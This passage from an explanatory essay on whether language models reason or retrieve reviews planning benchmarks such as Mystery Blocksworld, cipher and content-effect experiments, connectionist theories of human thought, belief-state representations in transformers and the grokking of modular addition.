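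Post-training adds to what the model can retrieve. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes it as "compiling the signal from the verifier into the model parameters", where the verifier is the program that checks answers. According to Kambhampati, a model that has absorbed enough examples of solution steps can stitch together a plausible result without learning a general procedure. This would explain why models have improved so quickly in mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers. It would also mean that each model has an "inference horizon", a limit on how far it can follow the steps. Newer models seem to have raised this limit, but Kambhampati says "most of the time they probably are not learning the algorithm".

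Kambhampati offers this as a working hypothesis and doesn't dispute what the models have achieved. When Quanta Magazine asked him about an OpenAI model's solution of the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, he said, "We are in wondrous times." Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the model reasons as a human would.

Kambhampati's own group had classified models differently in 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) called earlier models "approximate retrievers" but wrote that o1 seemed to have been trained to be an "approximate reasoner". The two labels may differ less than they appear to, since either could describe a process somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning. The more important question is which tasks such a process should fail at, and Kambhampati's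 group had a test for that.

### Planning problems in disguise

Kambhampati compares testing a language model to asking the old interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidates who heard it had to think, but anyone who answers it well today has probably read the answer in a book of interview questions. A language model was trained on most of those books, so it is hard to tell whether a good answer comes from reasoning or retrieval.

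His group's test uses Blocksworld, a classic puzzle in which a planner has to turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. The planner can pick a block up from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it. It can hold only one block at a time and can't pick up a block that has another on top of it. *PlanBench* (2022) is a benchmark built around such problems. Its disguised version of the puzzle, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the same rules but replaces the names of the actions and relations with unrelated words. "Pick up" becomes "attack", and a block "craves" another instead of being on top of it.

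Disguising the names is meant to remove whatever help a model gets from having read about stacking blocks. An ordinary planning program does equally well with or without the disguise because it doesn't use the meanings of the names. In Shea's terms, the change should hurt performance only if the computation is content-specific rather than content-independent.

Valmeekam and colleagues gave older models 600 problems with three to five blocks. Llama 3.1 405B had the best score on the plain version, 62.6%, but solved only 0.8% of the disguised problems under the same conditions. No model of that generation reached 5% on the disguised version. Even when the prompt explained how to translate the strange names back into ordinary ones, GPT-4 solved only 10%. A system with a general planning procedure could have translated the problem and then solved it about as often as a plain one, so these results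 are good evidence that the models depended on familiar wording.

The preview version of o1, the first reasoning model, did much better. It solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, though only 37.3% when the new names were random strings. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) found a similar drop in a second planning domain, from 94% to 52%. So o1 could often plan without familiar names, but it still relied on them a good deal.

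o1 also did badly on longer problems, scoring 23.6% on 110 plain ones that needed 20 to 40 steps. Any system that makes occasional mistakes will do worse on longer problems, because each step is another chance to make one. But suppose o1 had a fixed chance of getting each step right. Even if the short problems had all taken 2 steps and the long ones 40, its 97.8% on the short ones would imply 0.978²⁰, or 64%, on the long ones. The actual decline was much steeper, which is consistent with the idea of an inference horizon. Other factors may also have contributed. The longer problems had up to 20 blocks to keep track of, and Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had limited how many reasoning tokens this early version could use.

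The newest results come from Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), whose *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* now includes models from 2026. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight planning domains, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. For the disguised version, they replaced every name with a random string. They checked all the plans with a program and compared the models with leading planning programs, which had 30 minutes for each problem.

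| System | Blocksworld, plain (of 45) | Blocksworld, disguised | All domains, plain (of 360) | All domains, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 29 | 29 | 234 | 234 |

Under the disguise, GPT-4.1 lost all of its successes, GPT-5 lost about a quarter and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about 6%. These results are a serious problem for the 2024 version of the retrieval view, which treated the collapse under disguise as a sign of what language models are.

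Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains of thought and found that it often recognised the original puzzle from its structure, so a defender could reply that the disguise no longer works. The model recognised the puzzle consistently in four domains, including Blocksworld, and never in the other four. If recognition explained the high scores, the disguise should have lowered them much more in the domains the model didn't recognise. But the total fell from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others, a slightly smaller proportional drop.

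Another possible reply is that developers may have trained recent models on many disguised puzzles, so that random names are now familiar in themselves. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) gives a hint of this in its study of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. When the names were random strings, the model identified Blocksworld outright and needed only about 2,000 tokens, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for other disguises. But if such training has taught a model to solve new problems whatever the names are, the model has learned to do what the disguise was supposed to test.

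In the same study, QwQ-32B's accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% across 15 sets of substitute names. It did worst when the names suggested some other coherent activity, such as planting and harvesting, and better when the names were unrelated. So part of the drop on Mystery Blocksworld probably comes from misleading names rather than from having nothing to retrieve.

Kharlapenko and colleagues also averaged the model's internal vectors for each action at different points in the chain of thought. Over roughly the first 7,000 tokens, the vectors for the same action under different names became more alike. When the researchers took vectors from later in successful solutions and inserted them early in new ones, accuracy rose from about a third to as much as 43%. The model seems to infer what "attack" means in the puzzle and then use that meaning, which is hard to describe as retrieving a stored solution.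 The base model behind QwQ-32B showed much the same adaptation when it processed the same text, so reasoning training doesn't appear to have created this ability.

Familiarity still makes some difference. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) recast Blocksworld as an unfamiliar problem about rewriting graphs. Gemini 3 Pro still found highly efficient plans but did somewhat worse than on the original, probably because it had not seen the problem in this form. Progress has also been uneven, at least in smaller models. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave open models of up to 27 billion parameters eight kinds of question about planning. Larger models and longer reasoning did better at judging which actions are possible and what they lead to, but hardly any better at judging which goals are reachable.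 Similarly, o1-preview recognised only 27% of impossible Blocksworld problems and offered a complete plan for 54% of them. We would expect this mistake from a system that has learned what the steps of a plan look like but not how to search through the possibilities.

### Ciphers and probable answers

A second line of evidence comes from tasks with a single right answer, where the probability of that answer as a piece of text should not matter. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argued that a model trained to predict text would be sensitive to this probability anyway. One task was to decode a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message is, but GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the answer was an ordinary sentence from the news and 13% of the time when it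 was an improbable string of words, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

They explained the difference with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | answer) × P(answer)

For a perfect decoder, the first factor on the right is zero for every answer but one, so the second makes no difference. If the model's estimates are slightly off, several answers remain possible, and it tends to output the one most probable as text. For example, GPT-4 turned "Copyright Users" into "Prophetic Users". People do something similar when they read bad handwriting, so favouring a probable answer isn't in itself a sign of retrieval. But it is odd that GPT-4 had any uncertainty, because the rule allows only one answer and GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of the words in a separate test.

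The frequency of the task mattered too. Both models that McCoy and colleagues tested did much better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 2. A shift of 2 is no harder, but 13 is about 60 times more common on the web, where people use it to hide spoilers. A general procedure for moving letters back n places would work equally well for any n. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some cases are harder for models than others, not that models can't do the harder ones.

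Other results from the same period fit this view. According to *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten programming problems published before its training data ended and none of ten published afterwards. It was also much worse at running code in an invented version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. In the Python experiment, the researchers still saw some reasoning carry over to the unfamiliar version, and they concluded that memorisation and reasoning can exist together in the same model.

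*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on the preview of o1, found that the sensitivity to task frequency had largely gone. Earlier models were much worse at forming acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first, but o1 scored 99.9% and 100% on the two tasks. A difference between common and rare tasks reappeared only when the researchers made some of the tasks harder. o1 was still sensitive to how probable the answer was. On the cipher task, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. These results are two years old and may not hold for current models, but they suggest that training on checked answers weakens the influence of next-token prediction without removing it.

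### What the view predicts

If models work by approximate retrieval, their accuracy should drop when a problem keeps its logic but loses its familiar form. It should drop again with each new kind of change, because practice with one kind would not help with the next. Experiments with altered word problems test this. Wrong answers should also tend to be more typical of the training text than the right ones. As problems get longer, accuracy should fall faster than a constant error rate per step would explain. Inside the network, researchers should mostly find separate associations for separate kinds of content, and few procedures that work for all of them.

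New mathematical proofs by language models are harder to interpret. Most proofs by human mathematicians combine known techniques, so a system that recombines steps might also find new ones, particularly if it can make many attempts and something checks them. A proof is stronger evidence against the view if it needs a construction unlike anything in the literature, or if it is long and the model gets it right without outside checks.

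All of these predictions depend on what counts as similar to the training text. Millière and Buckner define interpolation as handling cases that are sufficiently similar to training examples "under an appropriate notion of similarity", and extrapolation as handling cases with little or no such support. If similarity means sharing words, Gemini 3.1 Pro extrapolates when it solves puzzles made of random strings. If it means sharing an abstract structure, solving the same puzzles may count as interpolation. In Blocksworld, the model often moves every block to the table and then builds the goal from scratch, a well-known strategy it may well have retrieved. But it must still choose the right block at every step in an arrangement it has never seen. Anyone who also calls that retrieval should say in advance what a model could do that would not count as retrieval.

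## The view that pattern matching is how people think too

Several psychologists agree with critics that language models only match patterns, but they think human reasoning is largely pattern matching too. They therefore reject the critics' usual assumption that people do something better. Both this view of human reasoning and the main objection to it are decades older than language models.

### Connectionism and its critics

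In the 1980s a group of psychologists and computer scientists developed connectionism, which treats the mind as a network of simple units that excite and inhibit one another. Language models descend from these networks. McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton (1986), in *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, asked what makes people smarter than machines, given that people are neither quicker nor more precise. They pointed to abilities that the computers of the time handled badly, such as recognising objects in a scene and understanding language.

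A companion chapter by Rumelhart, Smolensky, McClelland and Hinton, *Schemata and Sequential Thought* (1986), described how such a network might think. When an input arrives, the units raise and lower one another's activity until the network settles into a stable state, which serves as its interpretation of the input. The network does this without applying any rule of logic. Rumelhart and colleagues built a network of 67 units that plays noughts and crosses in this way. Some units become active when a line contains two of the network's own pieces, and they strongly support the square that would complete it. Others respond to two of the opponent's pieces and support a block. The network usually plays the square with the most support. The researchers also connected two such networks, one for each side, as a simple model of thinking ahead, and the pair played a whole game with no outside input.

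Howard Margolis, who taught public policy at the University of Chicago, applied a similar idea to human judgement in *Patterns, Thinking, and Cognition* (1990, first published in 1987). He thought that people jump to an interpretation from a few cues, and that even rule-following is a product of pattern recognition. On his account, a wrong answer in a psychology experiment is usually a sensible answer to some other question. In one famous experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Margolis thought they took "likely" to mean "believable", as people often do in ordinary life.

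In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that connectionism could not explain why thought is so orderly. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They called this property systematicity and explained it by supposing that people think in an inner language whose sentences have parts. To infer "Mary went to the store" from "John went to the store and Mary went to the store", such a mind needs only the rule that a sentence of the form "P and Q" implies each of its parts. The rule works whatever P and Q are about, which makes this a content-independent computation in Shea's terms. A connectionist network, as Fodor and Pylyshyn described it, infers "A" from "A and B" because the two went together in its training, so it might fail to infer "C" from "C and D".

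They also argued that a person's knowledge of a language covers endlessly many sentences, just as knowledge of addition covers endlessly many sums. Rumelhart and McClelland had questioned whether people have this unlimited ability, citing the sentence "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which is grammatical but which hardly anyone can follow. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that such failures come from limits on memory and attention. People often do better with more time or with pencil and paper, which seem to help them use what they know without changing it.

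*Systematicity redux* sets out the dilemma that this left for connectionists. Either their networks couldn't explain systematic thought, and so weren't an adequate theory of the mind, or they explained it by implementing an inner language, and so weren't an alternative to Fodor and Pylyshyn's theory. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, took a middle position, suggesting that a network can look, at a higher level, as if it were applying rules in sequence, while underneath it satisfies many soft constraints at once. A soft constraint is a preference that other preferences can outweigh.

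### Translating nonsense

Language models have since shown how much a large number of soft constraints can determine together. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, took a short passage about American law and replaced its content words, such as nouns and verbs, with random invented strings. The opening words, "In the United States, federal law has priority over any particular state's law", became "In the Staught Splunk, sprarb phlaint has phlol over any bredge strith's phlaint".

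The invented words have no meaning in themselves, but the word order, punctuation, capital letters and function words such as "the", "over" and "if" are unchanged. Endings such as "-ed" and "-ing" help a reader identify the verbs. Each invented word also replaces the same original word throughout, so a reader can see that "phlaint" keeps coming up.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google reasoning model, recovered most of the meaning: federal law has supremacy, a state law that conflicts with it is invalid, and federal courts had stopped a state from enforcing such a law. It also recovered that the example concerned labels, but it got the details wrong. The original was about labels on medical devices and a Massachusetts law on hearing aids, whereas Gemini's translation was about warnings on cigarettes and didn't name the state. Cigarette warnings are a much more familiar topic, so the retrieval view predicts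 this sort of error. But any sensible guesser would do the same, since nothing in the remaining clues points to hearing aids.

The passage came from the supplementary material of a published paper, so Gemini may have seen it in training. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas thought it more likely that the model had reconstructed the meaning, because no model they tried mentioned hearing aids. Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, tested GPT-5.1 more systematically. They scored each translation by its similarity in meaning to the original, with 1 for a perfect match. The average over 150 passages was 0.59, compared with 0.43 when they paired each translation with a random passage of the same genre. So the model usually recovered some of the passage's specific meaning, but far from all of it.

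They also compared nine unpublished student essays with nine published texts on the same topics. The essays averaged 0.61 and the published texts 0.69. The difference was not statistically significant, but nine pairs are too few to rule out a real one. The translation of one unpublished essay scored 0.92, and memory can't explain such successes with new texts. Memory clearly helped in some cases, though, because only texts from the training data, such as an excerpt from *Great Expectations*, came back almost word for word.

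Replacing every content word with "BLANK", which hides the repetitions, did not change the average score. Removing auxiliary verbs and prepositions lowered it to 0.50, and removing capital letters and numerals lowered it to 0.48.

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas explain these results with construction grammar, a theory that the linguist Adele Goldberg set out in 1995. On this theory, people learn a language as a large stock of constructions, which are patterns that carry meaning, rather than as a dictionary and a separate set of abstract rules. Some constructions are fixed, such as "kick the bucket". Others have a gap, such as "jog ___ memory", where "her" or "Bill's" fits but "envelope's" doesn't. The most general are templates such as subject-verb-object-object, as in "Lisa bought Mary a book". Because templates have meanings too, English speakers understand "He sneezed the napkin off the table"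 even if they have never heard "sneeze" used with an object.

A sentence made of invented words therefore still has a vague meaning, and the sentences around it can make that meaning more precise. Lupyan and Yang give the example "he lorped it on the molp", which could describe almost any way of putting something somewhere. If the speaker has just said that there was nowhere else to leave the car, "lorped" almost certainly means "parked". In a long passage made entirely of nonsense sentences, the sentences clarify each other in the same way, because each one rules out some readings of the others.

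The experiments are good evidence that the patterns models use can be very abstract, since a system that stitched together familiar sequences of words would have little to work with. They are weaker evidence that people think the same way, because most people can make almost no sense of the law passage. Lupyan and Yang point out, however, that people do better than they expect to. After adults in an earlier experiment read a 600-word children's story full of invented words, 38% correctly chose "an insect" as the meaning of "stronk", which stood for "cricket". Nobody chose it without having read the story.

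According to Lupyan and Yang, base models can't do the task, chat models without reasoning training do it badly, and only reasoning models do it well. A reasoning model can guess the topic, try the guess on each sentence and revise it, much as a person works on a coded message. This is quite different from the quick settling that the connectionists described. Lupyan and Yang acknowledge having only a vague idea of the mechanism, so "pattern matching" may describe just part of it.

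### Coffee, stew and logic

People's mistakes are more direct evidence about how they think. How well people reason often depends on what a problem is about, which wouldn't happen if they reasoned by content-independent rules. In a task the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a vowel always has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people get this wrong. They do much better when the cards show drinks and ages and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age, although the logic is the same.

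Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave people and models problems of this kind. Both did better on realistic versions of Wason's task, and both were more likely to judge a syllogism valid if its conclusion was believable. On simpler inferences, both were fairly reliable and content made only a modest difference. People also sometimes misapply definitions they know well. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas describe adults who could say what makes a number even but still mistook 798 for an odd number.

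Margolis explained people's choices in Wason's task by finding everyday situations in which each choice would make sense. The psychologist Dominic Massaro, in a review of Margolis's book, found this convincing but objected that Margolis could find such a situation for any choice, so the theory had "no predictive power". Researchers can partly answer this objection by using language models to predict which problems people will get wrong.

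Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested such predictions on everyday cause and effect. They wrote 433 short problems, each with a blank and two possible completions. In one problem, "The soup is on the table. Ali turns on the stove," the choices are that the soup then gets warmer or colder. In other problems, the blank was the cause instead of the outcome, or the problem was about directions, such as whether a painting north of Ali is still to the north after Ali turns around. The 142 human participants answered 55 problems each, and the 46 models answered all 433.

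People chose the right completion only 71% of the time, and changes that should not matter affected their accuracy. They got 64% of direction problems right when the landmark was a distant city, but 58% when it was a nearby object. In another set of problems that differed only in one noun, 79% of people realised that coffee on the table would get colder after Ali turned on the stove, but fewer than 1% realised this about stew. When a second group saw problems again, a wrong answer the first time raised the odds of another wrong answer almost fourfold, so the errors were not just lapses of attention.

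The models tended to do worse on the problems that people found hard. The best match was Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small open model from Google, which was right 61% of the time. Human accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's preference for the right answer across 22 groups of problems, divided by topic and question format. Agreement on individual problems was only moderate, but in 15 of the 22 groups the model predicted a person's answers about as well as the average of all the participants did.

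Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the parts of the model responsible for this match. They made small changes to each problem. Replacing "North" with "South" changes the right answer, but replacing "painting" with "mountain" does not. For each attention head, they took its output on a changed problem, inserted it while the model processed the original, and measured

Δ = D(original) − D(original with the head's output replaced)

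where D is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. A head is abstraction-sensitive if Δ is larger for changes like "South", and content-sensitive if it is larger for changes like "mountain".

The model had both kinds of heads. Switching off the most content-sensitive heads quickly weakened the match with people, but switching off the most abstraction-sensitive heads weakened it less than switching off random heads. The overall result was the same across 15 models. Studdiford and Lupyan concluded that the models give human-like answers because they match patterns. They don't claim that either models or people lack abstract knowledge. A person who thinks the painting is now to the south can stop, think again and see the mistake.

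The experiment is careful, but the removal result is less surprising for the problems that differ only in one noun. Within each of those sets, only the parts of a model that respond to the noun can make its accuracy rise and fall with people's, so removing such parts was always likely to weaken the match. The result for the main set is more informative because those problems also differ in structure.

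### What shared errors can show

Two systems can find the same problems hard for different reasons. Each problem had only two possible answers, so the match covers which problems people and models got wrong but not what kind of mistake they made. Models also learned from human writing, in which stew usually goes on the stove, so they might have picked up people's expectations without their way of reasoning. The match remained after Studdiford and Lupyan controlled for the frequency of three-word sequences and for how predictable each problem was to GPT-2. These controls rule out simple word association but not subtler kinds of imitation. Researchers also can't switch off parts of a person's brain to run the same test on people.

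The stew problem has another explanation, close to the one Margolis gave for Linda. Readers may assume that the story mentions the stove because Ali is about to heat the stew. They would then answer "warmer", and their reasoning from that assumption may be perfectly sound. Coffee on a table seems ready to drink, so the stove is less likely to suggest reheating it. If this explanation is right, content affects how people understand the problem, but the inference that follows could still be content-independent.

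The regularity of people's errors doesn't settle whether they think by pattern matching either. Studdiford and Lupyan argue that these errors are too consistent and predictable to dismiss as failures of performance. But people's mistakes in subject-verb agreement are predictable too, even though they know the rule.

The most capable models fit the view least well. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, far above people, and their answers resembled people's less because they avoided many of the mistakes that people commonly make. DeepSeek-R1 still resembled people in that it wrote longer chains of thought on problems they found harder. Studdiford and Lupyan could not examine the inside of these models, so their findings about attention heads apply to smaller models than the ones people argue about most. They suggest that better post-training has taught the most capable models to form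 abstractions suited to the task, without replacing pattern matching, but they have no direct evidence for this.

Changing the subject matter of a problem can change people's answers as well as a model's. Critics sometimes cite this effect as evidence that a model isn't really reasoning, but by that standard people don't reason either, whether or not they share a mechanism with models. The critics need a better argument, and they could point out that people can also reason in ways that don't depend on subject matter, as in mathematics.

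### How a pattern matcher could do mathematics

The connectionists had anticipated this problem. Rumelhart and colleagues asked how people could do logic "if our basic operations are not logical at all", and answered that people change the problem into one they are good at. Few people can see the answer to 343 × 822 at a glance, but someone who writes one number under the other can see that 3 times 2 is 6 and where to write the 6. They can then look at the changed page and recognize the next step. Each step takes only simple recognition, and the written layout keeps the steps in order. With practice, people can do the same thing with an imagined page. Rumelhart and colleagues thought that people solve syllogisms in a similar way, by imagining circles that overlap or stay apart.

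Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas give the same answer in modern terms. They describe language, numerals, mathematical notation, maps and diagrams as "cognitive prostheses" that let a pattern-matching mind handle larger and more abstract patterns. Studdiford and Lupyan add that abstract reasoning is rarely useful in everyday life, where the right conclusion usually depends on the particulars. They know of no evidence that training in formal methods makes people better at everyday problems like the ones in their paper. If people had a general ability to reason by rules, one might expect such training to help more widely.

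Fodor and Pylyshyn's point about pencil and paper is an objection to this answer. If paper only relieves memory, the person using it must already know the method, and that knowledge still needs explaining. Someone who can multiply 343 by 822 can also multiply 822 by 343 and, with enough time and paper, any other pair of numbers. The answer also has to explain where notation comes from. Rumelhart and colleagues replied that people usually inherit it from their culture and modify it slowly, but conceded that inventing a new notation might take a kind of abstract thinking that their account leaves out.

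The two sides may be closer than they sound. To multiply on paper, a person has to recognise a layout and then multiply whichever digits are in certain places. A pattern that accepts any digit in those places does the same thing as a rule with variables. This is the dilemma for connectionists again, and Smolensky would answer that the places accept some things more readily than others. Psychologists have to judge from behaviour whether that is true of people, but researchers can look inside a language model for circuits that treat everything in a given place alike.

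## The view that training builds computations inside the model

On the fourth view, a network sometimes has to learn a procedure to predict well, and that procedure explains its behaviour better than "pattern matching" does. Supporters of this view accept that models also memorise and take shortcuts. They cite a theoretical argument about prediction and experiments on the internals of trained networks, most of which are small.

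### Why a good predictor tracks hidden states

Much of what shapes a text, such as the writer's mood, is never stated in it. A hidden Markov model is a simplified case in which the source of the text is always in one of several hidden states. The current state determines the probability of each token and of each possible next state, and a reader sees only the tokens.

Suppose a diarist writes one word a day, either "walk" or "read". In a wet spell the word is "read" with probability 0.8, and in a dry spell it is "walk" with probability 0.8. Each day there is a 0.1 chance that the spell ends overnight. The diary never mentions the weather. Let r be the probability, given the earlier entries, that today is wet. If today's entry is "read", the probability that tomorrow is wet is

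r′ = [0.9 × 0.8r + 0.1 × 0.2(1 − r)] / [0.8r + 0.2(1 − r)]

The denominator is the total probability of "read" today. The numerator is the probability of "read" today and a wet day tomorrow, summed over the cases where today is wet and where today is dry.

Starting from r = 0.5, one "read" raises r to 0.74 and a second raises it to 0.84. If the first entry is "walk" instead, r falls to 0.26, and a "read" the next day raises it only to 0.57. The best estimate of the probability of another "read" is therefore 0.70 after "read, read" but 0.54 after "walk, read", even though both diaries end in the same word. However long the diary gets, r contains all the information in it that helps predict later entries. With more hidden states, a similar rule updates a list of probabilities, called a belief state.

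An ideal predictor computes this, but a real network might manage with something cruder. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sources with three to five hidden states. For a source with three states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible sequences form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear probe to predict the ideal probabilities from the network's internal states, each a list of 64 numbers. On sequences not used for fitting, the probe's outputs reproduced the fractal. When the researchers shuffled the data so that internal states were no longer paired with the right points, the probe's outputs collapsed into the middle of the triangle.

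A second source produced two random bits and then a third that was 1 if the first two differed and 0 if they matched. For this source, different belief states often give the same prediction for the next token and differ only in their predictions for later ones. The transformer still represented these states differently. Distances between its internal states closely matched the distances between ideal belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and matched differences in next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). Training encourages this because a distinction that doesn't help predict the next token may affect the loss several tokens later. The experiments show that the information is present, but Shai and colleagues did not find a circuit that updates the belief states.

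Real text has many hidden states at once, and storing a probability for every combination would soon become impossible. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent sources into a single stream of tokens. Tracking every combination would take 242 numbers, but tracking each source separately takes 10. After training, their transformers used about 10 dimensions, even though nothing in the tokens indicated that there were five sources.

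These networks were trained only on artificial sequences, but in *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found something similar in Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model trained on ordinary text. They gave it long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve, and after about 100 numbers its predictions came close to the true distribution. When the average changed from 300 to 700, the model's predicted average followed quickly. Its predicted spread first widened and then took about 300 numbers to settle, as one would expect while it was still unclear how the numbers were being generated.

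The internal states for different averages lay along a curve. Sarfati and colleagues tried to shift the average of the model's predictions from 300 to 500 by changing its internal state. Moving the state in a straight line towards the state for 700 made the predictions far too spread out, while moving it along the curve roughly kept their shape. This is better evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that the model's output depends on the structure.

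The evidence is weaker for natural text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had one language model write ordinary-looking text while an intervention pushed its internal state in one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one changed from time to time, always to one of its two neighbours. A small transformer trained on this text partly tracked the hidden direction (R² = 0.49). But a transformer trained on text in which the directions followed no such order still reached 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the score probably came from recognising the traces that each direction left in the words. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for belief states in Gemma 2 9B without knowing in advance what they would be about. Five of 13 candidates passed the main test, and none of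 three random comparison groups did. Only one of the five also did well when Levinson intervened on it, and the paper calls the findings preliminary. Even Gemma 2 9B is far smaller than the leading models.

### Addition on a circle

Finding information inside a network doesn't establish how the network uses it. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives an unusually complete explanation of how a network does one task, addition modulo 113. The task is to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and keep the remainder after dividing by 113, much as 10 o'clock plus 5 hours is 3 o'clock. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of them, and it eventually got nearly all the others right.

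The network adds numbers as angles on a circle rather than digit by digit. It represents each number as an angle, adds the angles using trigonometry, and finds the number whose angle matches the result. It does this on several circles at once, each with a whole number k called its frequency. On each circle, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, so increasing a by 1 moves it k/113 of the way round, and increasing it by 113 brings it back to where it started. The trained network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

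Its first step turns the inputs a and b into the sines and cosines of their angles. The middle of the network then combines these using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score, which on each circle is proportional to

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

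A cosine is never greater than 1, and it equals 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns. Because 113 is prime, this happens only when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, meaning that c is the right answer.

Take 100 + 40. The ordinary sum is 140, so the answer is 140 − 113 = 27. On the circle with k = 14, the number 100 has an angle of 140.2° and 40 has an angle of 344.1°, after removing complete turns. The first identity gives

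(−0.768)(0.962) − (0.640)(−0.274) = −0.563

and the second gives 0.827. These are the cosine and sine of 124.2°, which is also the angle of 27, so 27 gets the maximum score of 1.

With only one circle, though, a small error could lead to the wrong answer. On the circle for k = 14, the number 35 lies almost exactly where 27 does and scores 0.998. The other circles separate the two numbers. The table shows the scores for three possible answers, counting all five frequencies equally for simplicity.

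| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 28 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 35 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

A formula can fit a network's behaviour without describing how the network works, so Nanda and colleagues also tested their explanation by intervening on the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse. Removing everything except the five frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of the network's computation was slightly hurting its performance. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the network's 512 neurons with the trigonometric formulas that their explanation predicts, and the accuracy did not change.

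### From memorising to calculating

Before the network learned this method, it memorised the answers to its training sums, soon getting every one right while failing on nearly all other sums. Its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

To see what happened in the meantime, Nanda and colleagues took copies of the network from different points in training and removed the five frequencies from their outputs. This should barely affect a network that relies on memorised answers but badly damage one that uses the circles. The damage began to grow after about 1,400 passes, so the network was already building the general method while its accuracy on new sums stayed low. That accuracy rose suddenly after about 9,400 passes, when the memorised answers were fading.

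The cause seems to be weight decay, a common part of training that keeps shrinking every weight slightly. The circles produce correct answers with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so weight decay favours them once both are in place. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never switched to the circles. With enough training sums, accuracy on old and new sums improved together, without the delay.

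People often call abilities that appear this way "emergent", but they use the word in more than one sense. Some mean that an ability appears abruptly as models get larger or train for longer. Nanda and colleagues note that language models' scores on many benchmarks have jumped while their loss fell smoothly, and in their own network a gradual internal change preceded the sudden change in behavior. A test that scores only final answers can also make steady progress on the steps of a problem look like a sudden new ability. If a problem has ten steps and a model has a 50% chance of getting each one right, it solves about 0.1% of such problems. At 90% per step it solves 35%, and at 99% it solves 90%.

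Others call an ability emergent if nobody trained the model for it specifically. Millière and Buckner cite translation and mathematics in a model trained only to predict text. They conclude that researchers have to study trained models because they can't foresee everything training will produce. Critics reply that such abilities can often be traced to the training data afterward. For example, it isn't mysterious that a model produces plausible chess moves if its training text included thousands of games.

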